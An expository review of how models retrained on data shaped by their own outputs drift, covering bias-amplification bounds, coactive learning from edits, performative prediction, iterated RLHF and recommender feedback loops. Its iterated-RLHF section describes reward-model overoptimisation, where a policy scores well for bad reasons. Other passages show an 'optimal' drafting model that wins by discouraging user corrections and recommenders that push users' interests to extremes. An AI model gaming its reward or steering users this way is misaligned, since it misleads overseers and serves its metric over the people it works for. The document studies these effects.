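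Suppose the photos show women who work in healthcare, nothing in the pictures reveals whether they are doctors or nurses, and two-thirds of the existing labels are "nurse". A model that always gives the most likely answer will label every new photo "nurse". That is the most accurate guess for each photo, but it skews the overall mix of labels. If the data began with 200 nurses and 100 doctors, adding 300 photos labelled this way would raise the nurses' share from 67% to 83%. A model that samples, answering "nurse" at random two-thirds of the time, gets more individual photos wrong but keeps the share at 67%.

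Taori and Hashimoto turn this into a bound. Each round adds h examples with human labels (they write m) and k examples with labels from the current model. Let δ be the most by which the model's outputs can differ from its training data on the statistic of interest, such as the share of nurses. Then, however many rounds go by, the outputs never differ from the original human data by more than

((h + k) / h) · δ.

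The formula can be checked at the point where the bias stops growing. Suppose that people label 1,000 examples per round and the model labels 4,000, with δ equal to 1 percentage point. If the accumulated data are 4 points off, the model is at most 5 points off. Averaging 4,000 model labels that are 5 points off with 1,000 human labels that are 0 points off gives new data that are also 4 points off. This matches the bound, which is 5 × 1 = 5 points for the model. With equal numbers of human and model labels, the bound would be 2 points, and with no human labels there is no bound. The proof assumes that δ doesn't grow as the data accumulate, and that the photos people take and the way they label them don't change.

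The experiments roughly follow the theory. An image classifier learned from data in which half the pictures showed dogs. After 90 rounds in which the classifier labelled 80% of the new pictures, the share it called dogs had risen by only 0.8 percentage points. When it labelled half of the new pictures, the share rose by 0.3 points. Its accuracy improved because the dataset was growing. The classifier always gave its most likely answer instead of sampling one, but networks that fit their training labels very closely tend to reproduce the mix of labels anyway, much as sampling would.

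A model that labelled the people in photographs of activities was much less stable. In activities where about 70% of the human labels were female, the first model already labelled people female 90% of the time. With δ at 20 points, the bound exceeds 100% and so places no limit on the drift. After 16 rounds, the model labelled people female 97% of the time. In activities where men were the majority, its labels shifted towards male.

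The language experiment is closest to a writing assistant. GPT-2, a small early language model, completed sentences and then trained on a mixture of human completions and its own. One version used nucleus sampling, which draws each word at random from the more probable candidates. The other used beam search, which looks for a continuation that is highly probable as a whole. The researchers counted quotation marks as a sign of repetitive text. Over 13 rounds, the average per completion rose from 0.4 to 0.6 with sampling and from 2.5 to 5.7 with beam search. The second rise exceeded the predicted limit, probably because the researchers estimated δ from the first model's error, which can give too low a value. Training five times as long, until the model overfitted, reduced the final beam search average to 0.8, but it also made the model far worse at predicting new text, and a quarter of its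 five-word sequences came straight from the training data.

These experiments involved no edits, so applying their results to edits is an inference. One plausible way to do so is to treat each edit as part human and part model. With pull a, the user contributes a share 1 − a of the edit. This share replaces h/(h + k), so the bound becomes δ/(1 − a). In the email illustration, suppose each new model drafts 0.5 more formally than the edits it learned from. At a = 0.8 the drafts settle where 0.8m + 0.5 = m, which is 2.5, even though the writer edits every draft. At a = 0.5 they settle at 1. Pull alone did not stop the drafts from reaching 0, but it multiplies any error that training adds.

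The difference between sampling and choosing the most likely answer should matter here too. When the writer edits one email in ten, the most common target in the log is still the draft at 10. A model that samples will sometimes draft at 8, so the average will gradually fall as in the table, while a model that always produces its most likely text will keep drafting at 10. Misra and colleagues had their assistants pick the most likely word at every step, a common choice in research because it makes results repeatable.

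### Coactive learning and its guarantee

There is a well-developed case that systems can learn successfully from imperfect edits. *Online Structured Prediction via Coactive Learning* (Shivaswamy and Joachims, 2012) considers systems whose users improve on what they see without reaching the ideal, with examples from web search, film recommendation and corrections to machine translation. In each round the system presents an object yₜ, and the user responds with a slightly better one, ȳₜ. The system learns that ȳₜ is better, but never how good either object is.

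The guarantee depends on how much better. Let U be the user's utility, a number for how much the user values an object, and let yₜ\* be the best object available. Shivaswamy and Joachims assume that

U(ȳₜ) − U(yₜ) ≥ α [U(yₜ\*) − U(yₜ)] − ξₜ.

The user closes at least a fraction α of the gap to the best object, and the slack ξₜ records any shortfall. Their algorithm, the preference perceptron, describes each object by a list of features and gives each feature a weight. It presents the object with the highest weighted total. After the user responds, it adds the features of ȳₜ to the weights and subtracts those of yₜ. The average regret, meaning the utility lost per round by not showing the best object, is then at most

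(1/(αT)) Σ ξₜ + 2R‖w\*‖ / (α√T)

after T rounds. R limits the size of the feature lists, and w\* holds the weights that describe the user's true utility.

If users always close a fraction α of the gap, the slack is zero and the regret shrinks towards zero as rounds accumulate. Small improvements are enough, because they make the bound larger by a factor of 1/α but don't change the rate at which it shrinks. No algorithm can beat that rate in general, even if users return the ideal object every time. Retraining in batches also does little damage. Waiting for 100 edits between updates multiplies the second term of the bound by ten. A version of the guarantee holds even if corrections sometimes make things worse, as long as they help on average. *Learning Preferences for Manipulation Tasks from Online Coactive Feedback* (2016) applied this version to robot movements.

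In the email illustration, if the writer's dissatisfaction is proportional to the gap, then α is 1 − a. A pull of 0.8 gives α = 0.2, which makes the bound five times as large as for complete corrections. So an edit can stay close to the draft without breaking the assumption.

Shivaswamy and Joachims tested the assumption with 16 students who used Google to answer questions. Some of the students unknowingly received results in reverse order, or with the top two swapped. The researchers moved every result that a student had clicked to the top of the list, then used relevance judgements from five other people to compare the new order with the original. The new order was better for about 60% of queries and worse for about 10%. For most of the remaining 30%, the order had not changed, because the student clicked only the first result or nothing.

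*Coactive Learning for Large Language Models using Implicit User Feedback* (Tucker, Brantley and colleagues, 2024) applies the idea to writing assistants. It replaces the perceptron with any method that learns which of two texts is better, so the second term of the bound depends on that method's accumulated errors. The paper's algorithm, CoRLL, uses DPO and trains on each edit paired with its draft as soon as a batch is ready.

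The users in these experiments were simulated. A separately trained "expert" model supplied the improved texts, and its scores served as the true utility. In one condition, the expert rewrote only the last five or ten words or word pieces of a summary, so its edits depended heavily on the draft. The summaries still improved steadily. In another condition, the expert returned any answer that beat the draft, however narrowly. GPT-4 preferred the resulting summaries to those of the original model 67% of the time, compared with 56% for a model trained on ordinary comparisons between two of its own outputs. The result was still 67% when the feedback included mistakes, although by the end of training the text marked as better was actually worse in more than 35% of the pairs.

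These results support the claim that partial, noisy edits can teach a model a lot, but they provide less evidence about missing edits. When the expert found nothing better than the draft, Tucker and colleagues usually assumed the user couldn't improve the text, so they skipped the update. Shivaswamy and Joachims likewise suggest that an algorithm can discard unchanged results. This avoids learning something false, but the developer still can't tell whether the draft was ideal or the user merely let it pass.

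The bound reflects the difference. When the remaining gap is 2.62, the writer who ignores small gaps doesn't improve the draft, while α = 0.2 requires an improvement of 0.2 × 2.62 ≈ 0.52. The shortfall recurs every round, and dividing it by α gives a permanent regret of up to 2.62, the entire remaining gap.

Features that users fail to notice produce the same result more gradually. At first the edits fix visible faults, α is well above zero, and the drafts improve, as expected from the theory. Each round of training removes more of the faults that users notice, until most of the remaining faults are ones they don't. This may have been true from the start for Baumler and colleagues' participants, who left much of o4-mini's style in place and thought the result sounded like them. Such omissions differ from the mistakes in the CoRLL experiments, which became common because good drafts were hard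 to improve. If most users overlook the same trait, a larger log will contain more copies of it and hardly any corrections.

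## Performative prediction and what a stable model shows

In the email illustration, the drafts approach 0 for a writer who edits every one of them and stop at 2.62 for a writer who ignores small gaps. Both loops lead to a performatively stable model, but only the first ends with the drafts the writer wants. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) introduced the concept as part of a general theory of models that change the data they are meant to predict. In one of its examples, a bank's model predicts that an applicant will default, so the bank charges more interest, which makes the default more likely. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) calls such predictions self-fulfilling. Others are self-negating, as when a hospital predicts that a patient will be readmitted and prevents it with extra care. A draft with a positive pull is self-fulfilling,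 because the edit moves towards whatever the model wrote.

### Stable models and optimal models

The theory describes a model by its parameters θ. The distribution map D(θ) gives the distribution of data that results from deploying that model. In the email illustration, θ is the formality m of the draft, and D(m) contains a single outcome, the edit a·m + (1 − a)·s. The theory assumes the map is fixed, so deploying the same model a year later must produce the same distribution of data. It therefore doesn't cover a writer whose preferences have changed in the meantime.

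Let ℓ(z; θ) be the loss of model θ on a piece of data z, for example the squared distance between a draft and its edit. A model θₛ is performatively stable if

θₛ = argmin over θ of E[ℓ(z; θ)], with z drawn from D(θₛ).

No other model fits the data from θₛ's own deployment better, so retraining on those data returns the same model. A model θₒ is performatively optimal if

θₒ = argmin over θ of E[ℓ(z; θ)], with z drawn from D(θ).

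Here each candidate is judged on the data that it would produce itself.

Perdomo and colleagues show the difference between a stable and an optimal forecast with a biased coin whose bias depends on the forecast. For example, suppose the coin lands heads 60% of the time after a forecast of 50%, and each 10-point increase in the forecast raises the true chance by 3 points. The stable forecast is 64.3%, because the true chance is then 64.3% too. Under squared loss the optimal forecast is 75%, even though the coin then lands heads only 67.5% of the time. This forecast is too high, but it makes the coin more lopsided and therefore easier to predict, which lowers the average loss from 0.230 to 0.225.

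### When retraining converges

Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated retraining reaches a stable model under three conditions:

- The loss is smooth. Its slope with respect to θ changes by at most L for each unit of change in the model or the data.
- The loss is strongly convex. It curves upwards in θ everywhere, with a curvature of at least κ, so each dataset has one clear best model.
- The data respond only mildly to the model. Changing θ by one unit moves the distribution D(θ) by at most ε. The measure is the earth mover's distance, the least average distance that probability has to travel to turn one distribution into the other.

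Write G(θ) for the model that comes from retraining on D(θ). The conditions imply that

‖G(θ) − G(θ′)‖ ≤ (εL/κ) · ‖θ − θ′‖.

If εL/κ is below 1, each round brings any two starting points closer together, and all of them end at the same stable model.

For the email writer under squared loss, L and κ are both 2. Moving the draft by 1 moves the edit by a, so ε = a and the condition becomes a < 1. The distance to the stable point is multiplied by a each round, as in the formula 10 × 0.8ᵗ. At a = 0.8, the drafts get within 1 of the stable point in 11 rounds, compared with 12 under the theorem's general estimate. The stable point is s, the writer's own style, and it is also optimal, since a draft at m has a loss of (1 − a)²(m − s)² on its own edits.

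All three conditions matter. If the loss is linear in θ, retraining can jump between the two ends of θ's range forever, however weakly the data respond to the model. Some settings have no stable model. For example, if the outcome is 1 whenever the prediction is below one half and 0 otherwise, retraining alternates between predicting 0 and 1 forever.

Real editing easily breaks the theorem's conditions. A writer who ignores gaps of 3 or less leaves a draft with a gap of 3 alone but edits one at 3.01 down to 2.41, so the response jumps and no finite ε describes it. Every level within 3 of the writer's style is then stable, and where the drafts stop depends on the starting point. A neural network's loss also isn't convex in its weights, so the theorem is only a guide for a full language model.

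Perdomo and colleagues also show that stable and optimal models are close together when the response is mild. The distance between them is at most 2Kε/κ, where K is the steepest rate at which the loss changes with the data. On a formality scale from 0 to 10, squared loss has K = 20. At a = 0.8 the bound is 16, which is wider than the scale, so it gives the developer no information.

### Why neither notion measures benefit to the user

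Under both definitions, the loss determines what counts as a good model. With an edit log, the loss compares the draft with the edit and does not include what the writer would have liked best.

Perdomo (2025) proves in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* that a stable model can even have the highest possible loss once its effect on the data is counted. For example, suppose an event is certain to happen after any forecast above 50%, certain not to happen after any forecast below 50%, and a coin flip after a forecast of exactly 50%. The 50% forecast is stable and perfectly calibrated, since the event then happens half the time. Its squared loss is 0.25, but every other forecast would have had a lower loss on the data it produced, and a forecast of 100% would have had none. Yet on the data collected under the 50% forecast, every alternative looks worse. Similarly,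 a developer who tests new models on edits of the current model's drafts can't see how those models would perform on the edits they would themselves induce.

Choosing the optimal model instead removes this blind spot but can leave the writer worse off. In a version of the misranked drafts from the email illustration, the developer has only two models to choose from. One writes plain drafts at 4, with a pull of 0.5, and the other writes polished drafts at 10, with a pull of 0.9.

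| Model | Draft | Edit | Loss on its own edits | Other model's loss on those edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 4 | 2 | 4 | 64 |
| Polished | 10 | 9 | 1 | 25 |

Both models are stable, because each fits the edits of its own drafts better than the other would. The polished model is optimal because its drafts discourage changes. As a result, the writer, whose own style is at 0, ends up sending emails at 9 instead of 2.

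The problem is what the loss measures. Perdomo points out that the same definitions work with other losses, including ones that reward particular outcomes instead of accurate predictions. If the loss were the distance between the sent email and the writer's own style, the plain model would be optimal. But the log doesn't contain the email the writer would have written alone.

### Retraining a reward model four times

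*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) reports the closest experiment to this theory in language-model training. It tests a common remedy for overoptimisation, the tendency of a policy to score well with its reward model for bad reasons. The remedy is to collect new preferences on the latest policy's outputs, retrain the reward model and train the policy again.

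The researchers trained a policy of 410 million parameters on AlpacaFarm, a public set of instructions for simulating human feedback. A fixed "gold" reward model with 7 billion parameters stood in for the human labeller. In each round, the current policy wrote two answers to each of 1,000 instructions, and the gold model chose between them. The researchers trained a much smaller reward model on those choices, then trained the policy against it. They ran four rounds, with eight random seeds for nearly every method, and compared the small reward model's scores with the gold scores throughout.

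The gap between the two sets of scores narrowed from round to round. After the first round, policies with a KL divergence above about 200 from their starting point fell to negative gold scores. By the fourth round, policies at the same distance kept positive scores. Most of the gains came in the first three rounds, and some overoptimisation remained after the fourth with every method tested.

The choice of data made a large difference. Training the reward model on preferences from all rounds worked better than using only the latest round or a mixed sample of constant size. Averaging the reward models from different rounds gave no such advantage at the smallest size, though combining them worked better with larger ones. Restarting the policy from the original model each round also helped. Policies that continued from the previous round had trouble recovering once they had overoptimised.

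Pooling did worse in the email illustration, where imitating all past edits left the drafts at 5.38 after ten rounds instead of 1.07, because old edits are outdated targets. An old comparison between two answers remains true as long as the judge's preferences stay the same, so pooling should suit pairs of drafts and edits better than it suits imitation, although Wolf and colleagues tested neither.

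In an appendix, Wolf and colleagues connect their experiment to performative prediction. Each reward model leads to a policy, whose answers become the data for the next reward model. A performatively stable reward model would stay unchanged through this cycle, so the policy would find no errors in it to exploit. They argue that the convergence theorem generally doesn't apply, because it requires a mild response to changes in the reward model, and a small change can greatly alter the policy trained on it.

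The weight β on the penalty for departing from the reference policy determines how much a small change in scores can change the policy. Under the formula for the best policy, if the reference policy writes two drafts equally often, the odds of the higher-scoring one become e^(d/β), where d is the difference in their scores. Wolf and colleagues used β = 0.0001, so a lead of 0.001 gives odds of about 22,000 to 1, and reversing that lead reverses the odds. With β = 1, the same lead would barely matter. Their training stops well before it reaches this optimum, but the calculation suggests that a stronger penalty can restore a mild response. Breaking the condition removes a guarantee but doesn't mean that retraining must fail, and in the experiment the reward models kept improving.

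In the experiment, the policy determined which answers the gold model scored but not how it scored them. This is an important limit when applying the results to edits, because a draft influences the changes a user makes to it. The results are good evidence that fresh comparisons help a reward model catch up after the policy changes, but they give no evidence that fresh edits remove a habit that users leave uncorrected. Wolf and colleagues could also detect the remaining overoptimisation only because they had the gold scores, and a developer with an edit log has nothing equivalent.

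### Which signal survives retraining

The convergence theorem requires the model to have only a weak influence on the outcome, but in practice a model may determine most of it. Hardt (2026) studies this case in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, assuming that the outcome is a weighted sum of the model's own prediction and a stable signal that doesn't depend on the model. The formula for an edit has the same form, with the writer's own text s as the stable signal, weighted 1 − a, and the draft as the prediction, weighted a.

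Under squared loss, retraining converges whenever the model's weight is between −1 and 1. In Hardt's example, a click on a platform depends 90% on how the platform ranked the item and 10% on the item's quality, and retraining still eventually converges on quality. For the same reason, a strong pull toward the email draft slows convergence but doesn't prevent it. The result also holds when the weights differ between features, with each feature converging at its own speed. But if users always leave the draft's paragraph order alone, that feature has a pull of 1, and retraining can't recover the order they prefer because their edits contain no stable signal about it.

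Hardt shows that a penalty on large predictions makes retraining converge even when the model's weight is above 1. What survives is then the direction of the stable signal, such as the ranking of items, while their absolute values may be wrong. An edit that lies between the draft and the writer's own text has a pull of at most 1, so edits rarely need this remedy. RLHF's usual penalty is different, because it pulls the model towards an older model instead of towards zero. In the email illustration, suppose each round minimises

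(m − edit)² + 0.2 · (m − 10)²,

where 10 is the formality of the original model. If the writer corrected drafts completely, they would settle at 1.7. With a pull of 0.8 they settle at 5. The pull triples the bias that the penalty introduces, because each round of edits passes most of that bias on to the next.

Hardt also explains why keeping old data slows the loop so much. If the training pool keeps all past data and a fixed share s of each new batch is free of the model's influence, the error remaining after t rounds falls roughly as t^(-s). For the email writer with a pull of 0.8, s is 0.2, so doubling the number of rounds removes only about 13% of the remaining error.

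A developer can calculate both the pull, a, and the stable signal, s, from three successive models, without seeing any unassisted writing. In the illustration, the first three drafts are at 10, 8 and 6.4. The second change is 0.8 times the first, so a = 0.8. The writer's contribution to the first edit is 8 − 0.8 × 10 = 0, so s = 0, which is the writer's own style.

The calculation fails if the pull changes between drafts. If the second draft is more fluent and has a pull of 0.9, the sequence runs 10, 8, 7.2, and the same arithmetic gives a pull of 0.4 and places the writer's own style at 6.7. The calculation also fails if the writer's preferences drift towards the model, as they do in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* by Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026).

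Sampling error in one model also affects the data for the next. *Statistical Inference under Performativity* (Gao, Wen and colleagues, 2026) shows that confidence intervals can be much too narrow if they ignore errors inherited from earlier rounds. One test case is a system that chooses between language models and learns from the responses it has selected. In the email illustration with a pull of 0.8, suppose every round adds an independent random error of the same size. After many rounds, the total error is about 1.7 times as large as the error from the latest round alone. A nominal 95% interval based only on that round would contain the true stable level about 76% of the time.

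### Stable mixtures

When no single model is stable, a developer can choose at random among several. A mixture of models is stable if no single replacement would have had a lower average loss on the data that the mixture produced. In the example where retraining alternates between 0 and 1, the developer could deploy two models equally often, one that predicts just below one half and one that predicts just above it. Half of the outcomes are then 0 and half are 1, and no fixed prediction fits them better than one half.

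Farina and Perdomo (2026) prove in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* that a developer can find such mixtures however the data respond to the model. The developer needs a "no-regret" algorithm, which updates the model as data arrive and achieves an average loss almost as low as that of the best fixed model in hindsight. Many standard methods, including gradient descent, have this property when the loss is convex. Choosing at random among all the models the algorithm produced gives a stable mixture.

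Reaching stability can take many deployments, but companies may replace a model only a few dozen times a year. In *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments*, Farina and Perdomo (2026) reduce the number to roughly d · log(1/e), where d is the number of parameters and e is the permitted error. They also show that no method can do much better when high accuracy is required. If the original convergence conditions hold, the developer can average the resulting mixture of models into one stable model.

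The advantage for edits is that these results allow for thresholds, such as a writer who ignores small gaps. The number of deployments required might be practical for an assistant with ten adjustable style settings, but not for one that retrains billions of weights. The results also still guarantee only stability, and deploying drafts at 2.62 forever already satisfies that guarantee for the writer who ignores small gaps.

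### When drafts change what happens next

The results so far treat each piece of data as a separate event. In reinforcement learning, an action can change the situation in which the next action takes place. For example, a formal draft might set the tone of a correspondence and so affect the next email the writer has to answer. In performative reinforcement learning, deploying a policy also changes the rewards and the rules by which one situation leads to another.

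Mandal (2026) shows in *Local and Global Stability in Performative Reinforcement Learning* that even mixtures can fail to be stable in this setting. Local stability is still achievable without assumptions. A policy is locally stable if no alternative looks better when the developer weights the alternative's choices by how often the current policy encounters each situation. A different policy might still do better by leading to situations that the current one rarely encounters. For a writing assistant, the developer could find no room for improvement in the logs even though another way of drafting would lead to easier correspondence.

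Most work in this field has aimed at stable policies. *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Chen and Huang, 2025) gives the first algorithm that provably reaches an optimal policy in a practical amount of computation. The algorithm tries slightly different policies, observes the reward each earns in the environment that policy creates, and moves in the direction that increases reward. The proof requires the environment to respond smoothly to policy changes, and the objective to include a term that favours varied behaviour strongly enough to outweigh that response.

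An assistant trained this way would learn from how its drafts affect its users as well as from their edits. If the reward is higher when users edit less, learning from that effect works against the writer in the two-model illustration. Ordinary retraining would keep the plain model once it was in place, because it best fits the edits its own drafts induce, but a search for the optimal model would replace it with the polished one.

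## What recommender systems show about learning from one's own influence

Online services that suggest films, songs or news faced this feedback loop long before writing assistants did. A recommender system scores the available items for each user and shows the highest-scoring ones. The developer logs what the user clicks and trains the next version on the log. Users can only click on items the system has shown them.

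Such a loop can mislead the developer even if users never change, because the log has no feedback on items nobody saw. It can also change the users, who may come to like what they keep seeing. Fybish and Susnjak list these as separate mechanisms. A lender that uses a predictive model to approve loans has a gap in its data because it never learns whether the people it turned down would have repaid. If a decision changes the person it concerns, the data may be complete but describe someone different. The log in the email illustration also has a gap if every draft is at 10, whether or not the writer's style changes. More varied drafts would fill that gap, but they wouldn't undo a change in the writer.

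### Simulated users whose tastes never change

Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2017), in *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*, isolated the effect of the gap by simulating 100 users with fixed tastes. Every item had a fixed value to each user, who knew about 98% of it before choosing. The recommender knew none of it. In each round, ten new items appeared and each user took the item with the highest

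n^(−0.8) × (value known to the user),

where n is the item's position in the list. An item in second place had to look 1.7 times as valuable as the first to win, and an item in tenth place 6.3 times.

Four of the recommenders learned from data, ranking items by popularity, by the match between an item's tags and the user's profile (content filtering), by what the user's contacts had chosen, or by hidden dimensions of taste inferred from everyone's choices (matrix factorisation). For comparison, a fifth listed items at random and a sixth listed them by their true value to the user. The researchers either trained each recommender once, halfway through 100 rounds, or retrained it in every round after the first ten.

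To measure how alike users had become, the researchers paired each user with the most similar other user and divided the number of items both had chosen by the number either had chosen. They compared this overlap with the overlap under the ideal recommender, because people with similar tastes should choose some of the same things. After a single training, the overlap rose slightly above the ideal level and then fell back. With repeated training, it kept rising under every system except the random one, without a matching gain in value to the users. Users paired at random also became more alike, most under the popularity ranking and least under content filtering.

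The loss of value was uneven. Users who got less value than they would have from the ideal recommender tended to overlap more with their nearest neighbour. Chaney and colleagues suggest that people with unusual tastes may lose most, because the models represent them poorly.

This is an early simulation, and its users respond strongly to an item's position, although the results held for other position formulas. It shows that behaviour can converge even when tastes don't change, so a developer who sees users growing more alike in the logs can't conclude that they now want the same things. Chaney and colleagues also warn that tests on logged data favour recommenders similar to the one that produced the log, much as edits of GPT-4's suggestions inflated GPT-4's score.

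### Interest that feeds on itself

*Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues, 2019) models a user whose interests change. The user's interest in item a at step t is μₜ(a), which is positive for liking and negative for dislike. In the basic case, interest in an item rises when the user clicks on it and falls when the user sees it and doesn't click. Interest is weakly degenerate if its distance from the starting point, ‖μₜ − μ₀‖, eventually exceeds any limit, even if it later returns. It is strongly degenerate if the distance grows without limit and eventually stays above any given bound.

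Weak degeneracy requires only that interest always has some chance of rising when it is above a certain level and some chance of falling when it is below. An interest that moved up or down by the toss of a fair coin would meet this condition without any reinforcement. Strong degeneracy also requires that each step has a maximum size and that, on average, high interest rises and low interest falls by at least some fixed amount. The theorem assumes this self-reinforcement, so it isn't evidence of whether real people's interests behave this way.

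The simplest version of the model shows how much depends on the assumption. Suppose that

μₜ₊₁ = (1 + k)μₜ + h.

If k is positive, interest moves exponentially away from its balance point. If k is between −2 and 0, interest settles at −h/k. An email writer whose preference moves a fixed share of the remaining distance towards an unchanging draft is an example of the second case. The preference may end up at the draft, but it won't move past it.

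Jiang and colleagues then simulated a user with self-reinforcing interests, who was shown five of 100 items at each of 5,000 steps. They compared five recommenders. The first, the "oracle", knew the user's current interests and always showed the top five items. The second chose the items whose clicks moved interest most. Two bandit algorithms, Thompson sampling and UCB, learned from clicks while trying out items they were uncertain about, and the fifth system chose at random. Interests moved fastest under the second recommender, followed by the oracle, Thompson sampling, UCB and random choice. The second recommender also earned the most clicks in the long run. All but the random system soon narrowed their recommendations to five items.

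Exploration, in the form of small random errors added to the oracle's scores, made interests change faster because it uncovered items for which the user's interest responded more strongly to clicks than it did for their initial favourites. Larger errors slowed the change again. Even random recommendations moved interests to extremes, though slowly.

Adding new items limited drift more reliably. If the pool never grows, the system must show at least one item an unlimited number of times. When the pool grew by five items per step, the same number the system showed, interests stopped drifting under random choice and both bandit algorithms. With slower growth, they still drifted under Thompson sampling. Under the oracle, they drifted at every growth rate because it kept showing the same top-ranked items instead of new ones.

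The theory is a useful guide to what to look for, but its scope is narrow even within the simulation. The researchers drew each item's response to a click from the range −0.01 to 0.01, so for about half of the items a click lowers interest. The paper's formula pulls interest in those items back towards zero, although the paper says that interest in every item goes to an extreme.

### Experiments with real users

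Chaney and Stewart later joined a larger team that tested real viewers. *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports four experiments with 8,883 people on a copy of YouTube's interface. In three of them, participants watched a first video about gun control or the minimum wage, then chose up to four more, each from a list of four. A "slanted" list had three videos on the same side as the last one watched and one on the other side, while a "balanced" list had two from each side.

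The slanted list raised the share of liberal videos people watched by 6 percentage points among liberals and lowered it by 12 points among conservatives. People picking at random from the lists would also have shifted by about 12 points. Attitudes barely changed. The experiments could reliably detect shifts of 0.02 to 0.04 on a policy scale from 0 to 1, and most comparisons showed none. The exceptions were shifts of 0.03 among conservatives and 0.05 among one group of moderates, both in the same study. In the fourth experiment, participants who watched a fixed sequence of increasingly extreme videos ended up with much the same views as those whose sequence stayed at one level.

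A developer who had only the viewing log would have seen choices move towards one side and might have inferred that tastes had moved too. The survey showed that almost all of the change was in what was on offer.

The sessions lasted 23 minutes on average, compared with a median of 101 seconds in the similar persuasion experiments that Liu and colleagues reviewed. When the slanted list followed the first video, moderates' views also shifted slightly with the side that video took, so the scale could register persuasion. The experiments are therefore good evidence against a large immediate effect on these two issues, but they can't rule out a small effect that builds up. The experiments would have missed a shift of 0.005 per session, but over 40 sessions it would add up to 0.2 if none of it faded. The recommendations also didn't use participants' longer viewing histories. Nobody retrained the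 recommender on participants' choices, so the experiments tested only the part of the loop in which recommendations change attitudes.

*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports a longer experiment that did find a shift. It randomly assigned 4,965 American users of X to the algorithmic feed or a chronological one for about seven weeks in 2023. Switching from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one moved users' views on policy and current events 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction, but switching the other way had no significant effect on views. Neither switch changed party loyalty or hostility towards the other party.

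People new to the algorithm began following conservative activists whose posts it had promoted. Those accounts would have stayed in their feeds after a return to chronological order, which probably explains the asymmetry. Gauthier and colleagues caution that people who had chosen the chronological feed, about a quarter of the sample, may also differ from the rest in ways the survey didn't measure. In an earlier study of Facebook and Instagram, switching off the algorithm left political attitudes unchanged. The newer result still weakens the inference that the algorithm had never affected those attitudes, because its effects could have persisted after it was switched off. A trial that switched off an email assistant could mislead in the same way if writers had saved its phrases as templates.

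Researchers can also run the feedback loop during the experiment. In *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization* (2025), hundreds of participants used rankings that updated in response to their activity. The paper concludes that rewarding engagement and personalising the rankings worsen extremism and polarisation.

### Correcting for what the system chose to show

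If the developer knows how likely each observation was to enter the log, arithmetic can repair part of the gap. Schnabel, Swaminathan and colleagues (2016), in *Recommendations as Treatments*, adapted a method from medical statistics, where doctors choose who gets a drug much as a recommender chooses who sees a film. For N pairs of users and items, the estimated average is

(1/N) Σᵢ δᵢ/pᵢ,

where the sum covers only the pairs in the log. The quantity to average is δ, such as a rating or a prediction error, and p is the probability that the log would contain that pair. An observation with p = 0.1 turns up only a tenth of the time, so it counts ten times when it does.

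Suppose 1,000 people could rate a horror film. Half are horror fans who would give it 5 stars, and the other half would give it 1, so the true average is 3. The system shows the film mostly to fans, and everyone who sees it rates it.

| | Fans | Others |
|---|---|---|
| People | 500 | 500 |
| Chance of seeing the film | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Expected ratings in the log | 400 | 50 |
| Weight of each rating | 1.25 | 10 |
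| Weighted number of ratings | 500 | 500 |

The plain average of the logged ratings is (400 × 5 + 50 × 1)/450 ≈ 4.6. The weighted average is (500 × 5 + 500 × 1)/1,000 = 3.

This weighting makes the estimate noisier. If the others' chance of seeing the film were 0.01, about five ratings would stand for 500 people, and one rating more or less would move the estimate by 0.1. If their chance were zero, there would be no ratings from them to weight. The method therefore needs a recommender that sometimes shows people items it doesn't expect them to like.

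Schnabel and colleagues first tried the method on film ratings they had filled in artificially so that they knew the right answers. The plain average ranked two sets of predictions in the wrong order, while the weighted estimates matched their true errors. On real song ratings from Yahoo, weighting cut the mean squared error from 1.89 to 0.99, measured on songs the researchers had picked at random for people to rate. On coat ratings, it cut the error from 1.20 to 1.09. Users had chosen which songs and coats to rate in the training data, so the researchers had to estimate the probabilities. *Bias and Debias in Recommender System* (2020), a survey of the field, calls checking such estimates an open problem in all but simple cases. Chaney and colleagues also tried weighting in a preliminary test with repeated training, and it made users less alike while giving them more value.

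Weighting assumes that showing an item doesn't change the user's opinion of it. Suppose the film appears with a high predicted rating, and the people who dislike horror give it 2 stars instead of 1. The weighted average becomes 3.5, however accurate the probabilities are. According to ERIM's *Understanding the Effects of Recommender Systems on Consumer Views and Behaviors*, a talk summary from a Dutch management institute, predicted ratings sway people's own ratings even right after they try the product. *De-biasing user preference ratings in recommender systems* adds that the swayed ratings then contaminate the system's training data. These ratings are the closest parallel in this field to edits shaped by a system's own draft.

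### Clicks and edits compared

Edits have one large advantage over clicks, which is that they can add text to the log that the system never offered. Suppose the assistant in the email illustration offered two finished emails, at formality levels 10 and 8, and the writer, whose own style is at 0, could only pick one. The writer would pick 8 every time, and the log would never contain anything less formal unless the developer tried less formal drafts. A writer who edits every draft adds less formal text to the log in each round of retraining, without any deliberate exploration by the developer. This makes the gap in the log a smaller problem here than in recommender systems.

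When a user leaves a draft unedited, the developer learns that it was acceptable, which is little more than a click would show. In one respect the unedited draft is less informative, because a click on a list shows which of several items the user chose, while a single draft is shown without alternatives. Accepting a code completion unchanged is much the same as clicking on it. As an assistant improves and people edit less, its log becomes more like a recommender's, and the warnings from recommender research apply more strongly.

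A draft also shapes the wording of the reply, while recommending a film doesn't change the film. Weighting can therefore correct for how often each kind of draft appears, but not for the pull each draft has on the edit. Suppose the writer's own style is at 0 and the assistant drafts at 10 nine times in ten and at 4 the rest of the time. With a pull of 0.5, the edits land at 5 and 2, and their plain average is 4.7. The developer can calculate the probability of each kind of draft instead of guessing it, and can then weight the edits as if both kinds were equally common. The weighted average is 3.5, which is correct for an even mix of drafts but still well above the writer's own style.

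For the same reason, users can become more alike sooner. In Chaney and colleagues' simulation, users stayed too similar only when the developer kept retraining the recommender. Baumler and colleagues' participants edited drafts from a model that never learned from their edits, and the edited texts were still more alike than the texts participants wrote unassisted.

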